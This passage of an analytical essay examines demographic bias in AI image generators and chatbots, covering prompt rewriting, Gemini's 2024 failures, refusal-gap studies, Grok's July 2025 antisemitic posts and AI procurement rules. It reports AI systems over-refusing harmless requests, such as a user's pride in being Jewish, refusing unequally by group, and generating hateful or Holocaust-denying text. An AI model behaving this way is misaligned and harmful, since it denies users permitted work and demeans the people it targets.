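Overall, 70.6% of the people in OpenAI's pictures were men, and 93.7% of those in Google's were women. Pooling all 3,200 pictures gives 61.5% women, a fairly balanced figure that is far from the share for either model. The software classified about 96% of the faces from each model as white and found no Black or Asian people in Google's 1,600 pictures. Most of the people from both models looked like young adults, with average estimated ages of 27 for Google and 32 for OpenAI.

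The figures for race are less certain than those for sex. Google's pictures showed noticeably darker skin than OpenAI's, even though the software classified nearly everyone in both sets as white. Balestrio suggests that make-up and lighting explain part of the difference. He also used the companies' APIs, so ChatGPT or the Gemini app might return different people. The gap between his figure and OpenAI's own figure of 67% white for GPT-4o therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's newer models became less varied.

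Besides sex, race and age, image generators also fill in how attractive a person is. Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, tested 27 generators with prompts that gave a racial or national group, a sex and an occupation but never mentioned looks. They had 550 Americans rate some of the generated faces and some photographs of real people from 1 to 7. For all 23 generators with enough rated pictures, the generated faces averaged 0.34 to 2.06 points higher than the real ones.

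Faces generated from "Nigerian", "Black" and "Ethiopian" prompts had the lowest scores on all three automated measures. The measures themselves could be biased towards white faces, so the researchers also applied them to photographs. On one measure, the gap between white and Black people was 0.23 standard deviations in photographs and 0.61 in generated pictures. Bias in the measure alone would not explain why the gap was larger in generated pictures.

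Alvero and colleagues then tested whether such faces affect how people judge real job candidates. Participants who had seen highly attractive generated faces rated the same real candidates as less trustworthy and less employable, and advanced fewer of them to interview. Retouched photographs had no such effect. The researchers selected the most attractive generated faces, so the effect of typical output may be smaller. Still, this is firmer evidence of an effect on real people than the earlier image-search experiments provided. A developer who adjusts only race and sex would not address this effect.

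### Rewriting the prompt

In July 2022, OpenAI changed DALL·E 2 so that its pictures of people would "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". According to OpenAI's announcement, *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the technique is applied at the system level when a prompt describes a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

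We can infer little about the final mix from a twelvefold increase. The starting rate was at most about 8%, because 12 times a higher rate would exceed 100%. If it was 2%, users saw diverse people only 24% of the time after the change. Besides, users were asked whether the pictures included diverse people, and pictures could include them without resembling the world's population.

OpenAI's announcement does not explain how the technique worked. With DALL·E 3, OpenAI described using prompt rewriting, which software can carry out in four steps:

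1. Detect whether the prompt asks for a person. "A firefighter" does, and "a fire engine" does not.
2. Check whether the prompt already gives the traits in question. "A Black firefighter" gives a race but no sex.
3. Add the missing traits, choosing them at random or according to a target mix. "A firefighter" might become "a South Asian woman who is a firefighter".
4. Send the new prompt to the image generator.

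A short formula gives the resulting share of women:

share = (1 − r)p + rq

Here p is the share of women without rewriting, r is the fraction of prompts that the software rewrites, and q is the share of rewritten prompts that ask for a woman. For example, 5% of a generator's firefighters might be women without rewriting. If the software rewrites 80% of prompts and asks for a woman in half of those, the share of women rises to 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.41, or 41%.

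The share of women stays below half because the prompts the software misses still produce men 95% of the time. Asking for a woman in 61% of the rewritten prompts would bring the overall share to about 50%, but it would overcorrect some users' requests to make up for others. The formula also assumes that the generator always draws the traits it receives.

An instruction to diversify the people in generated pictures can work well with one generator and fail or backfire with another. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) tested such instructions on pictures of five occupations. Google's Imagen 4.0 and the open model Stable Diffusion XL Turbo responded strongly, DALL·E 3 responded little, and Grok-2 Image often overcorrected until the people were uniform again.

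After the early trial of DALL·E 3 produced mostly white, young and female people, OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's rewriting instructions to specify more diverse people. It compared several versions on a test of the behaviour it wanted, with scores that are meaningful only relative to each other. The untuned instructions scored 60.8 and the tuned ones 64.0. Adding a second rewriting step by another language model raised the score to as much as 77.1. OpenAI knowingly launched with the weaker correction, which scored 64.0, because a second step would have added delay and complexity.

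Rewriting prompts also introduced mistakes. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human characteristics to things that weren't human. Traits could also spread from one person to another. OpenAI tested a prompt for a concert with a woman playing the violin beside a male guitarist. When the prompt described the guitarist as Asian, the violinist tended to look Asian too, although the prompt didn't give her race. Rewriting software therefore has to describe everyone in a scene, because a trait added to one person may change the others.

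Language models can also skew which people appear in pictures when nobody has asked for diversity. Many newer image generators use a language model to interpret and expand the prompt, following a built-in system prompt. Park and colleagues compared four such generators with four older designs, using 1,024 prompts and ten pictures per prompt. The generators with language models followed prompts more closely, but their pictures were further from showing demographic groups in equal shares. Specifying one trait could also reduce variety in the others. For example, "a female civil engineer" often produced a white woman with blonde hair.

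When the researchers removed the built-in instructions, the processed prompts contained far fewer words about sex and other demographic traits. They then had the language model write new instructions for each prompt, which kept the traits that the user specified and varied the rest. This reduced the skew and, for one generator, Qwen-Image, added only about 5% to the computation. Their measure would still count a generator as biased if it accurately showed a mostly female profession as mostly female, so the improvement is in variety and not necessarily in accuracy.

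### Gemini's pictures of people in 2024

In early February 2024, Google let users generate pictures of people with its chatbot, Gemini. Users who asked for German soldiers from the Second World War got pictures of people of several races in Nazi-era uniforms. Gemini also refused some harmless requests for pictures of people. About three weeks after the launch, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people.

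Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, apologised on 23 February. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, wrote that Google's users come from all over the world and may want a range of people when they ask for football players or someone walking a dog. He gave two causes for the failure. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for cases "that should clearly not show a range". Over time, the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and treated some harmless prompts as sensitive. Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any particular group, and that a user who asked for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get one.

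The first fault changed people's traits when the context had already settled them, while the second left users without images of people whose traits they had specified. Raghavan did not say whether the tuning applied to the image model, the prompt rewriting or both, so his account does not show that rewriting alone caused the faults.

The four rewriting steps are still enough to produce the first fault. For the prompt "a German soldier in 1943", the software detects a person. It then looks for a race and a sex and finds neither, because "German" is a nationality and "1943" is a date. It adds a word such as "Black" or "woman", and the generator draws what the new prompt describes. Every step works as designed, but none checks whether the context already settles the missing traits.

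If the generator would otherwise draw no women among these soldiers, p in the formula is 0. The 80% rewriting rate and equal shares that bring firefighters close to balance would then wrongly make 40% of the soldiers women.

A list of exceptions for historical prompts would help with the soldier, but many contexts only partly determine a person's traits. A few women were judges in 1943, so a picture of a female judge from that year is not an error, but a set of pictures in which half the judges are women would be misleading. Some historical prompts also contain no date. Software can recognise "the founding fathers" as historical only if it has information about who they were.

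Google brought back pictures of people in late August 2024 with a new model, Imagen 3. Engadget's *Gemini will soon generate AI images of people again* reported that paying customers who used Gemini in English would get them first. According to 9to5Google, Google had made technical improvements and improved its test sets, adversarial testing and product principles. It still did not allow photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, or any pictures of children. In these statements, Google did not explain how Gemini now decides when to show a range of people.

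OpenAI's 2025 card includes a test for this kind of error, which uses prompts with only one acceptable answer, such as "the founding fathers", and counts how often the people have the expected traits. DALL·E 3 scored 92% and GPT-4o's generator 97%. The prompts also include "a stereotypical Indian person", so a generator scores higher if it draws a stereotype when a user asks for one. The test leaves out the intermediate cases, such as the judge in 1943, because they have no single correct answer.

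### How much accuracy diversity instructions cost

Wan and colleagues measured the trade-off on a larger scale. They had GPT-4o propose historical events and groups of participants, then used Wikipedia to determine which races and sexes took part. Two people checked 130 of the 756 entries and found about 93% of the labels correct.

The researchers asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 to draw each group, with and without an added diversity instruction, such as a request for people "from diverse racial groups". Their main accuracy score is the share of groups that a picture correctly includes or leaves out. For example, if only white people took part in an event and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people, it correctly includes or leaves out five of the seven racial groups and scores 71%.

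On the entries about race, DALL·E 3 scored an average of 64.9% without a diversity instruction and about 56.5% with one. It depicted roughly two and a half wrong groups per picture without the instruction and three with it. Stable Diffusion's score fell less, from 63.7% to about 60%. Wan and colleagues report that diversity instructions reduced accuracy by an average of 11.03%.

The diversity instructions caused errors, but the pictures were already wrong about a third of the groups without them, so removing the instructions would not make historical pictures accurate. Some of these errors may come from the software that classified the faces, which can mistake one race for another. The results for sex are less reliable than those for race. For one instruction, the table gives identical figures for the two generators on all four measures, which suggests a copying error.

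The researchers then had a language model consult Wikipedia and add what it found to the image prompt, while keeping the diversity instruction. DALL·E 3's accuracy on race rose to about 69%, higher than with no diversity instruction. Telling the model to think step by step brought accuracy on race back near its original level, but not accuracy on sex. In some cases the model correctly identified that only men had taken part in an event, then included women in its plan because the instruction called for diversity.

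This is the most useful result in the study, because it suggests that a developer can keep varied pictures of firefighters without showing women in the German army. But the method needs a historical record, so it cannot help with a fictional court or a stock photograph of a judge, where no fact determines who should appear.

### Recognising when a difference matters

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that Gemini's images of racially diverse Nazis came from a wider problem, which is that most fairness tests treat any difference between groups as a fault. They reviewed 37 earlier tests of language models and found that 32 rewarded a model for ignoring group differences. But some differences are facts. For example, the American military draft applies only to men. In another of their examples, Gemini suggested the actor Benedict Cumberbatch to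 play the last emperor of China.

One benchmark has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the correct answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Four sets concern facts, such as which workers are overrepresented in an occupation. The other four concern values, such as who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party.

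Wang and colleagues score each set in two ways. Difference awareness is the share of correct answers on questions where the difference between groups matters. Contextual awareness falls when the model picks a group in questions where the difference doesn't matter. Suppose a model correctly picks a group in 600 of the 1,000 questions where the difference matters, and wrongly picks one in 200 of the 1,000 where it doesn't. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000, or 0.60, and its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200), or 0.75.

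Google's Gemma-2 9B and OpenAI's GPT-4o had nearly perfect scores on existing fairness tests but rarely scored above 0.75 on these tests. Among the ten models tested, the more capable ones had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Instructions to be unbiased lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. After such an instruction, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation could change its answer to "neither". Models encouraged to notice differences also distinguished between groups when they shouldn't have.

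These were text questions, so they don't measure how often an image generator will misjudge a prompt. The answers counted as correct on the values questions also depend on the researchers' values, and someone who opposes affirmative action would reject some of them. The factual questions are harder to dispute, and an instruction to be fair made models worse at some of those too.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a more hopeful explanation in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* They argue that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment when they have to identify a difference and decide what follows from it in one step. Their method has the model first judge whether the situation calls for equal or different treatment, then use that judgement to answer the question. Across ten models and the four sets about values, this method had the best difference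 awareness in 28 of 40 comparisons.

That score counts only questions where a difference matters, so a method could raise it just by making models favour different treatment. The researchers also found that some errors moved to the first step, and that correcting the first judgement did not always improve the final answer. Still, prompt rewriting would suit a similar division. Software could first decide whether the context settles a person's traits and, if it does not, decide whether to add any. For the soldier in 1943, the context settles them, so the software would add none.

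### Rewriting that users cannot see

Prompt rewriting can be as hard to trace as a refusal. A user who types "a firefighter" and gets an image of a South Asian woman may keep rephrasing the prompt, even though its wording didn't cause the result. OpenAI announced its 2022 change but didn't show users what the system had done to a particular request.

The complaint is justified, but it applies equally to systems that don't rewrite prompts. Nobody tells users that a generator would otherwise draw a man 95% of the time. The built-in instructions that Park and colleagues studied were also invisible, and they skewed the pictures even though they weren't meant to increase diversity. Hidden rewriting is therefore a reason to disclose the changes, not a reason to prefer the model's own default. Disclosure is easier for rewriting than for training because the added words are ordinary text.

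A developer could show the rewritten prompt beside the picture and let the user edit it. The person who asked for a 1943 soldier would see the word that caused the error and could delete it. A permanent label reading "South Asian" and "woman" beside a firefighter might make her look like the product of a quota, so a panel that users can open would be better. OpenAI points out that people can already specify traits or change their personalisation settings, but these controls are of limited use to someone who doesn't know what the system added.

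Offering several pictures would leave more of the choice to the user. Wang and colleagues recommend this approach and cite Google's translation service, which translates the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" as both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" because the Turkish doesn't specify the doctor's sex. An image service could return four pictures of a judge. If it chose the sex in each picture at random with equal odds, all four judges would be the same sex in one set out of eight, so it would have to plan the set as a whole to guarantee a mix. It would also have to check the context, because pictures of women would be wrong in a set showing German soldiers from 1943.

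## Whether any setting can be neutral, and what governments require

People who dislike a developer's choices about words and depictions often ask for a neutral system. They may want the developer to leave the trained model alone, or they may want the system to treat every group's name the same way, balance viewpoints, or state only facts. These demands can conflict, even on a simple question.

### Four meanings of neutrality

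Suppose a user asks a chatbot why most judges are men. If the developer leaves the trained model alone, the chatbot will tend to repeat the most common explanation in its training text. As with pictures, that default still reflects earlier choices about the training data. A model with no tuning at all is also a poor chatbot, because it may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. In practice, leaving the model alone can only mean not tuning it further on a particular subject.

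Treating every group's name alike means that the chatbot answers this question as willingly as it would answer "Why are most nurses women?" Both answers should meet the same standard of evidence, even if the explanations differ. A chatbot that applies this rule too literally makes errors where the facts differ between groups, as they do for the American military draft.

To balance viewpoints, the chatbot might mention discrimination in appointments, differences in career preferences, and the small number of women who entered law decades ago. The developer then has to decide which explanations to include and how much space to give each. Balance suits questions about values, such as whether affirmative action is fair, but it is a bad rule for questions that evidence has settled, because it would give Holocaust denial equal space in an answer about the Holocaust.

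A chatbot that states only facts could give the share of judges who are women and stop there, but that wouldn't answer the question. If it goes on to explain the share, it has to choose which causes to mention. An answer that mentions only career breaks and one that mentions only biased appointments could both be accurate, but readers would draw opposite conclusions from them. The facts-only rule also doesn't cover jokes and fiction, where many of the disputes over slurs and stereotypes arise.

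### The swap test

Equal treatment of group names is the easiest of these ideas to measure. In a swap test, researchers write requests with a blank where the group's name would go, fill it with different groups, and compare how often the model refuses. If it refuses 60% of the requests about one group and 20% of the same requests about another, the gap is 40 percentage points.

For *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) filled 800 templates with the names of 41 groups and sent the resulting 32,800 requests for demeaning text to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. The models refused most often when the target was Mexican, Jewish or transgender, and least often when it was American, Canadian, French or Taoist, though GPT-4o's refusal rates did not differ by gender to a statistically significant degree. Every request asked for harmful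 text, so refusing was always correct, and the models' mistake was to comply with requests about groups such as the French.

Jokes are harder to judge. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, swapped the identities of the person telling a joke and the person it was about. One of their 80 templates asked for a one-liner in which a speaker from one group mocks the appearance of someone from another. They used 33 identities and sent 48,400 such requests to five models. The table shows some of the largest gaps in refusal rates, in percentage points. In each pair, the models refused more often when the joke was about the group named first.

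| Pair | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, wealthy | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
| Physically disabled, able-bodied | 50.0 | 47.5 | 63.8 | 48.8 | 10.0 |
| Gay, straight | 45.0 | 37.5 | 41.3 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| Black, white | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| Jewish, atheist | 31.3 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 8.8 | 3.8 |

Claude refused 54 more of the 80 requests when a wealthy person joked about a poor one than when the roles were reversed, a gap of 67.5 points. With 80 requests in each direction and refusal rates near 50%, chance alone could produce a gap of about 15 points, so small gaps are weak evidence of a real difference. GPT-4o's 15-point gap between Jewish people and atheists, for example, was not statistically significant.

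Swapping the roles changes both the speaker and the target, so Kim and colleagues also sent requests that named only the target. Compared with those requests, naming a straight speaker raised Claude's refusals of jokes about bisexual people by 20 points. Naming a blind speaker lowered refusals by 15.6 points on average. The models therefore responded to the speaker's stated identity, which anyone can make up.

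The gap alone does not show which of the two refusal rates is wrong. The templates mixed friendly requests with malicious ones, and Kim and colleagues argue that a model should refuse the malicious ones in both directions and stop blocking harmless jokes just because they name a group. A gap close to zero isn't necessarily good either, because a model that insults everyone on request would score zero, and so would a model that refuses every joke. Reports of the gap should also give the refusal rates for friendly and malicious requests separately.

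Some models refuse even harmless or positive messages about a group. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open models and found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52% of those that mentioned Latinos. An older Llama model refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. The prompts about different groups weren't identical, so these results are weaker evidence of unequal treatment than a swap test would provide. They are good evidence of over-blocking, since nothing in the message about Jewish pride called for a refusal.

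### When the words have different histories

A swap test assumes that the two versions of a request are equivalent except for the name. That is reasonable for "Black people" and "white people", which are both ordinary names, but not for slurs. English has insulting words for white people, but none has the n-word's history of slavery and segregation, and on Antony's account that history is what makes a slur offensive. A model that spells out an insult for white people and masks the n-word would fail a word-for-word swap, but it could be applying the same rule to both, which is to mask any word likely to hurt many readers badly.

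Someone who considers this a double standard can object that the rule lets the developer decide whose history counts. The objection has some force, because a developer could cite history to excuse any gap it happened to produce. The developer can respond by stating in advance which words it treats differently and why, so that outsiders can dispute the list.

Praise is a harder case. The phrases "white pride" and "Black pride" are not equivalent, because white supremacists use the first as a slogan, while the second spread among people whom segregation had taught to be ashamed. Caution with the first is therefore reasonable. But a user who asks for a poem about being proud to be white may be thinking of Irish grandparents, and a flat refusal treats that user as a supremacist. A model could apply one standard to both groups by writing a poem about either kind of pride without claiming that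 the group is superior.

History can therefore justify treating particular words and slogans differently, but it is a poor reason to write plain insults about one group and refuse to write them about another. A swap test is most informative when it uses ordinary group names, and slurs and slogans are tested separately.

### The argument that no setting is neutral

Some critics reject the whole idea of a neutral system. One critic quoted in *Trump’s ‘anti-woke AI’ order*, a 2025 news article, called pure objectivity "a fantasy". The argument can be set out in four premises:

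1. A system has to respond to every request in some way, and a refusal is a response.
2. The response depends on choices about training data, tuning and filters, and leaving a default in place is also a choice.
3. When people's values conflict over a request, every possible response suits some of those values better than others.
4. A setting is neutral only if it favours nobody's values.

It follows that no setting is neutral on requests of this kind.

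The first two premises are hard to deny. The third is true of contested requests but not of most others, such as converting miles to kilometres, which doesn't conflict with anyone's values. The fourth is the weakest, because people often call a procedure neutral even though its results favour someone. A football referee who awards a penalty helps one team, but he is impartial if he would have made the same decision with the teams swapped. A swap test checks a model for impartiality in this sense.

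Someone who accepts all four premises can still compare settings. Al Hasan and Biswas found on one benchmark that Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.30% of harmful ones. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the figures were 0.80% and 0.16%. Qwen did better on both, so on this evidence it had the better setting, whichever mistake one considers worse. The benchmark covers safety in general, not only content about groups, but the same reasoning applies when a developer can narrow the gap between two groups without making the model write more abuse about either.

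Critics can reply that someone still has to choose which groups to swap. Kim and colleagues compared poor and wealthy people, although OpenAI's 2025 rules did not list wealth as a protected trait. A developer that tested only the listed traits would miss that gap. Any claim to be "more even-handed" therefore depends on which comparisons were made, which is a reason to publish them along with the score.

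### Grok in July 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs Grok as a chatbot and as an account that replies to posts on the social network X. In early July 2025, the system prompt that xAI published for Grok told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, the account praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and linked people with Jewish surnames to anti-white activism. xAI deleted posts, removed the instruction from the published prompt, and said it was now blocking hate speech before Grok posted it.

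In an apology on 12 July, xAI blamed a software update that had reactivated old instructions for about 16 hours. The instructions were for Grok to say things bluntly without fear of offending the politically correct, reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and reply like a human. xAI said these instructions, not the underlying model, led Grok to echo users' extremist posts. xAI removed the old code and published the new system prompt.

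The instructions that xAI blamed differed from the published line it had deleted four days earlier. That line also required claims to be well substantiated, and the antisemitic posts plainly were not. Several instructions were active at once, so the public record does not show how much each contributed. xAI could have separated their effects by running the same model on the same posts with one instruction removed at a time, but it did not publish such a test.

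The Grok case is good evidence that a few sentences in a system prompt can change a model's behaviour drastically, and that telling a bot to match the tone of hostile strangers is dangerous. It is weak evidence about looser policies in general, because Grok's instructions pushed it towards giving offence. A rule can let a novelist request a bigot's dialogue without telling the model to make bigoted remarks unprompted in public.

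xAI released Grok 4 that week. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found coverage of the scandal and answered "Hitler". It also looked up Musk's opinions before answering some controversial questions. xAI said it had changed the prompt to correct both problems. On 14 July, six days after the antisemitic posts, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI and three other AI companies.

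### The US order on "woke" AI

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), an executive order on AI purchasing. The order describes "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as one of the most destructive ideologies that developers can build into a model. It cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, which matches Gemini's 2024 images. It also cites a model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races, which is in effect a failed swap test.

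The order lets agencies buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (quoted in Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into the outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

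This exception makes the order narrower than its title suggests. A developer that publishes its rule against slurs could argue that users can readily see the judgment behind it. That argument is plausible but uncertain, because the order does not mention slurs.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) directs agencies to carry out the order mainly by collecting documentation from vendors. Agencies must request a vendor's acceptable use policy, a model or system card, instructions for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. They may also ask for system prompts, the kinds of output that filters restrict, and the results of bias tests, such as those using paired prompts on political topics. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

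The guidance came out on 11 December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. It expires after two years unless the Office extends it. For image generators, agencies only have to use it, where practicable, as a guide to what documents to request, even though one of the order's main complaints was about generated pictures.

### How federal buyers applied the order

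The Department of Energy (2026) made the guidance mandatory for its own purchases in May. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, initially went further. The first draft of its *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) wrote the ban on partisan judgments into the contract and prohibited AI systems from refusing government requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". Taken literally, this wording would have let an agency override a developer's own rule against hateful content for any lawful purpose, although the vendor would not have had to retrain its model.

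Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the critics of a revised draft of GSA's AI clause, and the "unbiased AI principles" were one point of dispute (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA then removed most references to those principles, along with the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. The final clause instead requires "reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). A vendor has seven days to report a change that materially increases bias.

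According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, the clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking will follow. It applies when the government buys a language model or a product in which one is a material feature, but not when a contractor uses one internally.

The government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. A vendor no longer promises neutrality, but it can lose business if its model fails a test whose criteria the government chooses. In *‘Hallelujah’*, Will (2026) found that people who had commented on the drafts were relieved by the final version but still worried about how it would work in practice.

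The Pentagon kept the original language. Harper reports that a memo of 20 October 2026 requires compliance with both principles and supplies template contract terms, which the Pentagon's departments can adapt to the risk of each purchase. A company that sells the same model to several agencies may therefore have to meet different versions of the same order.

### Censorship or careful buying?

Supporters can argue that a government, like any customer, may insist on accurate products. An agency buying a research assistant has good reason to reject one that changes the race of historical figures. By its own terms, the order also applies only to purchasing. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes the order's statement that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. The disclosure rules are useful whatever one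 thinks of DEI, because an agency that receives a system prompt and a list of filtered subjects can find restrictions that are usually hidden.

The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, argued that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable. Vagueness is part of the problem, because a company that can't tell which answers an official will consider ideological has an incentive to avoid the subject or adopt the administration's view. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, said in *Trump's 'anti-woke AI' order* that the administration throws anything it dislikes into a "pejorative pile of woke". The order's only example of a dogma is DEI, which gives this criticism some support. The later budget office guidance restates the principle without the example.

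Both sides can draw on US free-speech law. The government may generally decide what to buy. But in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require American groups to adopt a policy against prostitution in order to receive money for fighting AIDS. The condition was unlawful because it governed the groups' own beliefs and not just the programme the government was funding. By analogy, a rule about the model delivered to an agency is easier to defend than one about the company's public chatbot.

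In practice, it is hard to keep the government's requirements for the models it buys from affecting the models the public uses. A company that builds all its products on one model may tune that model to satisfy the government as its largest customer, and the public then gets the government's preferred version even though no law requires it. A better arrangement would use system instructions that customers can add themselves, which the budget office's guidance mentions. An agency could set its own rules this way without changing anyone else's chatbot.

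### China's keyword library and refusal tests

China's rules do not aim at political neutrality. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, covers generative services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and lists 31 risks. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", such as subverting state power, harming the national image or promoting ethnic hatred. Nine concern discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality, regional origin, gender, age, occupation, health or other traits, but the list does not name sexual orientation.

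An appendix on assessment methods sets out what a provider has to prepare.

| Item | Minimum size | Minimum coverage | Updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 | 200 for each of the eight political risks, 100 for each of the nine discrimination risks | Weekly |
| Test questions for generated content | 2,000 | 50 for each of those 17 risks, 20 for each of the other 14 | Monthly |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 20 for each of the 17 risks | Monthly |
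| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 20 for each listed subject | Monthly |

The minimums for individual risks add up to only 2,500 of the 10,000 keywords, including 900 for discrimination. A provider could fill the rest of the library with political terms. Keyword matching has the same weaknesses as any banned-word list, but the standard also calls for classifiers.

At least 90% of sampled outputs must be free of all 31 risks. In the refusal test, according to the compliance website Tech Jacks Solutions, a model must refuse at least 95% of 300 questions, so it could wrongly answer at most 15. Under the standard's 2024 predecessor, a model should also refuse no more than 5% of the questions it ought to answer.

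Like Anthropic's and Google's later system cards, the standard counts unjustified refusals. The questions a model should answer include ones about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health. The answers must still avoid harming the national image, and the standard measures accuracy partly by "mainstream perception". A model could pass by repeating the official account of every event, because the test measures whether it answers and not whether it presents other views.

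The standard is formally a recommendation. Tech Jacks Solutions notes that such standards become mandatory in practice when regulators refer to them, and this one supports the process by which services register with the authorities. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the text, questions how closely Chinese companies will follow it while they rush to release new models.

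### What EU law leaves open

The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not list forbidden words, prescribe a mix of people in generated pictures or require political neutrality. It does require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which can include large-scale harm to fundamental rights. One stereotyped picture of a judge is unlikely to count as such a risk, but a model that demeaned a minority across millions of conversations might. For high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, the Act requires checks on whether training data could lead to unlawful discrimination. It also requires deepfakes to be labelled as artificial, but the label does not indicate whether a picture is demeaning.

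Other laws deal with hateful content more directly. A 2008 EU decision requires member states to criminalise public incitement to violence or hatred against groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. It doesn't cover sex, sexual orientation or disability, although some countries' own laws do. Most stereotypes, and many uses of slurs, fall well short of incitement, so a developer that blocks them in Europe is usually applying its own policy rather than a legal requirement.

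The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users report illegal content, and the largest must also assess and reduce the risks their services create. But it forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor everything users post. The law fits a bot that posts publicly on a social network better than a private chat, where a generated insult may reach only the person who asked for it.

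European authorities have opened or widened investigations under these laws because of Grok's outputs. In November 2025, Grok wrote in French on X that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been designed for disinfection against typhus, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in France, and Paris prosecutors added the posts to an existing investigation of X. In January 2026, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its platform. The immediate cause was the sexualised pictures of real people that Grok had produced at users' request, not Grok's political instructions.

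## Who decides

If no setting for a contested request suits everyone's values, someone has to choose one. For any rule, it helps to ask who writes it, who can change it, who must follow it, and who can appeal when a system applies it.

OpenAI lets any employee propose changes to its Model Spec, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final text. Deployers and users cannot amend the document, but they can override its defaults for themselves, though not its ban on hateful content. The people an output describes have none of these powers. A classmate who is abused in a user's scenes, for example, may never learn that the scenes exist.

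### Developers answer for their products

A developer can correct a model in every product that uses it, and it faces the lawsuits and bad publicity when the model goes wrong. It is also more closely connected to a chatbot's insults than a social network is to its users' posts. Evelyn Douek, who studies technology companies' speech rules at Stanford Law School, said of Meta that the legal questions remain open, but that producing troubling material is morally different from letting a user post it.

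Douek was commenting on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that staff and contractors used when building and training the company's chatbots. Reuters reported on it in August 2025. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the Reuters story, reports that the standards prohibited hate speech but allowed statements that demean people for their protected characteristics. For example, they allowed a paragraph arguing that Black people are "dumber than white people". According to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens*, the standards allowed such statements unless the language was explicitly dehumanising. OpenAI's 2025 ban, by contrast, covered both demeaning and dehumanising language.

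Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. The document described its examples as acceptable but not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". After Reuters sent questions, Meta removed the passages that let chatbots flirt with children, and a spokesman called those passages erroneous. He said Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had raised, and the company declined to release the updated document. Meta did not comment on the race example, so that permission may well have stayed in force.

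A company can hardly be held accountable for a rule that nobody outside it knows. Meta changed the passages about children only after the document leaked, and critics could not have disputed the passage on race before then. The programmer Willison (2025) called documents like this some of the best available documentation of how chatbots can be expected to behave, and wanted companies to disclose more of them.

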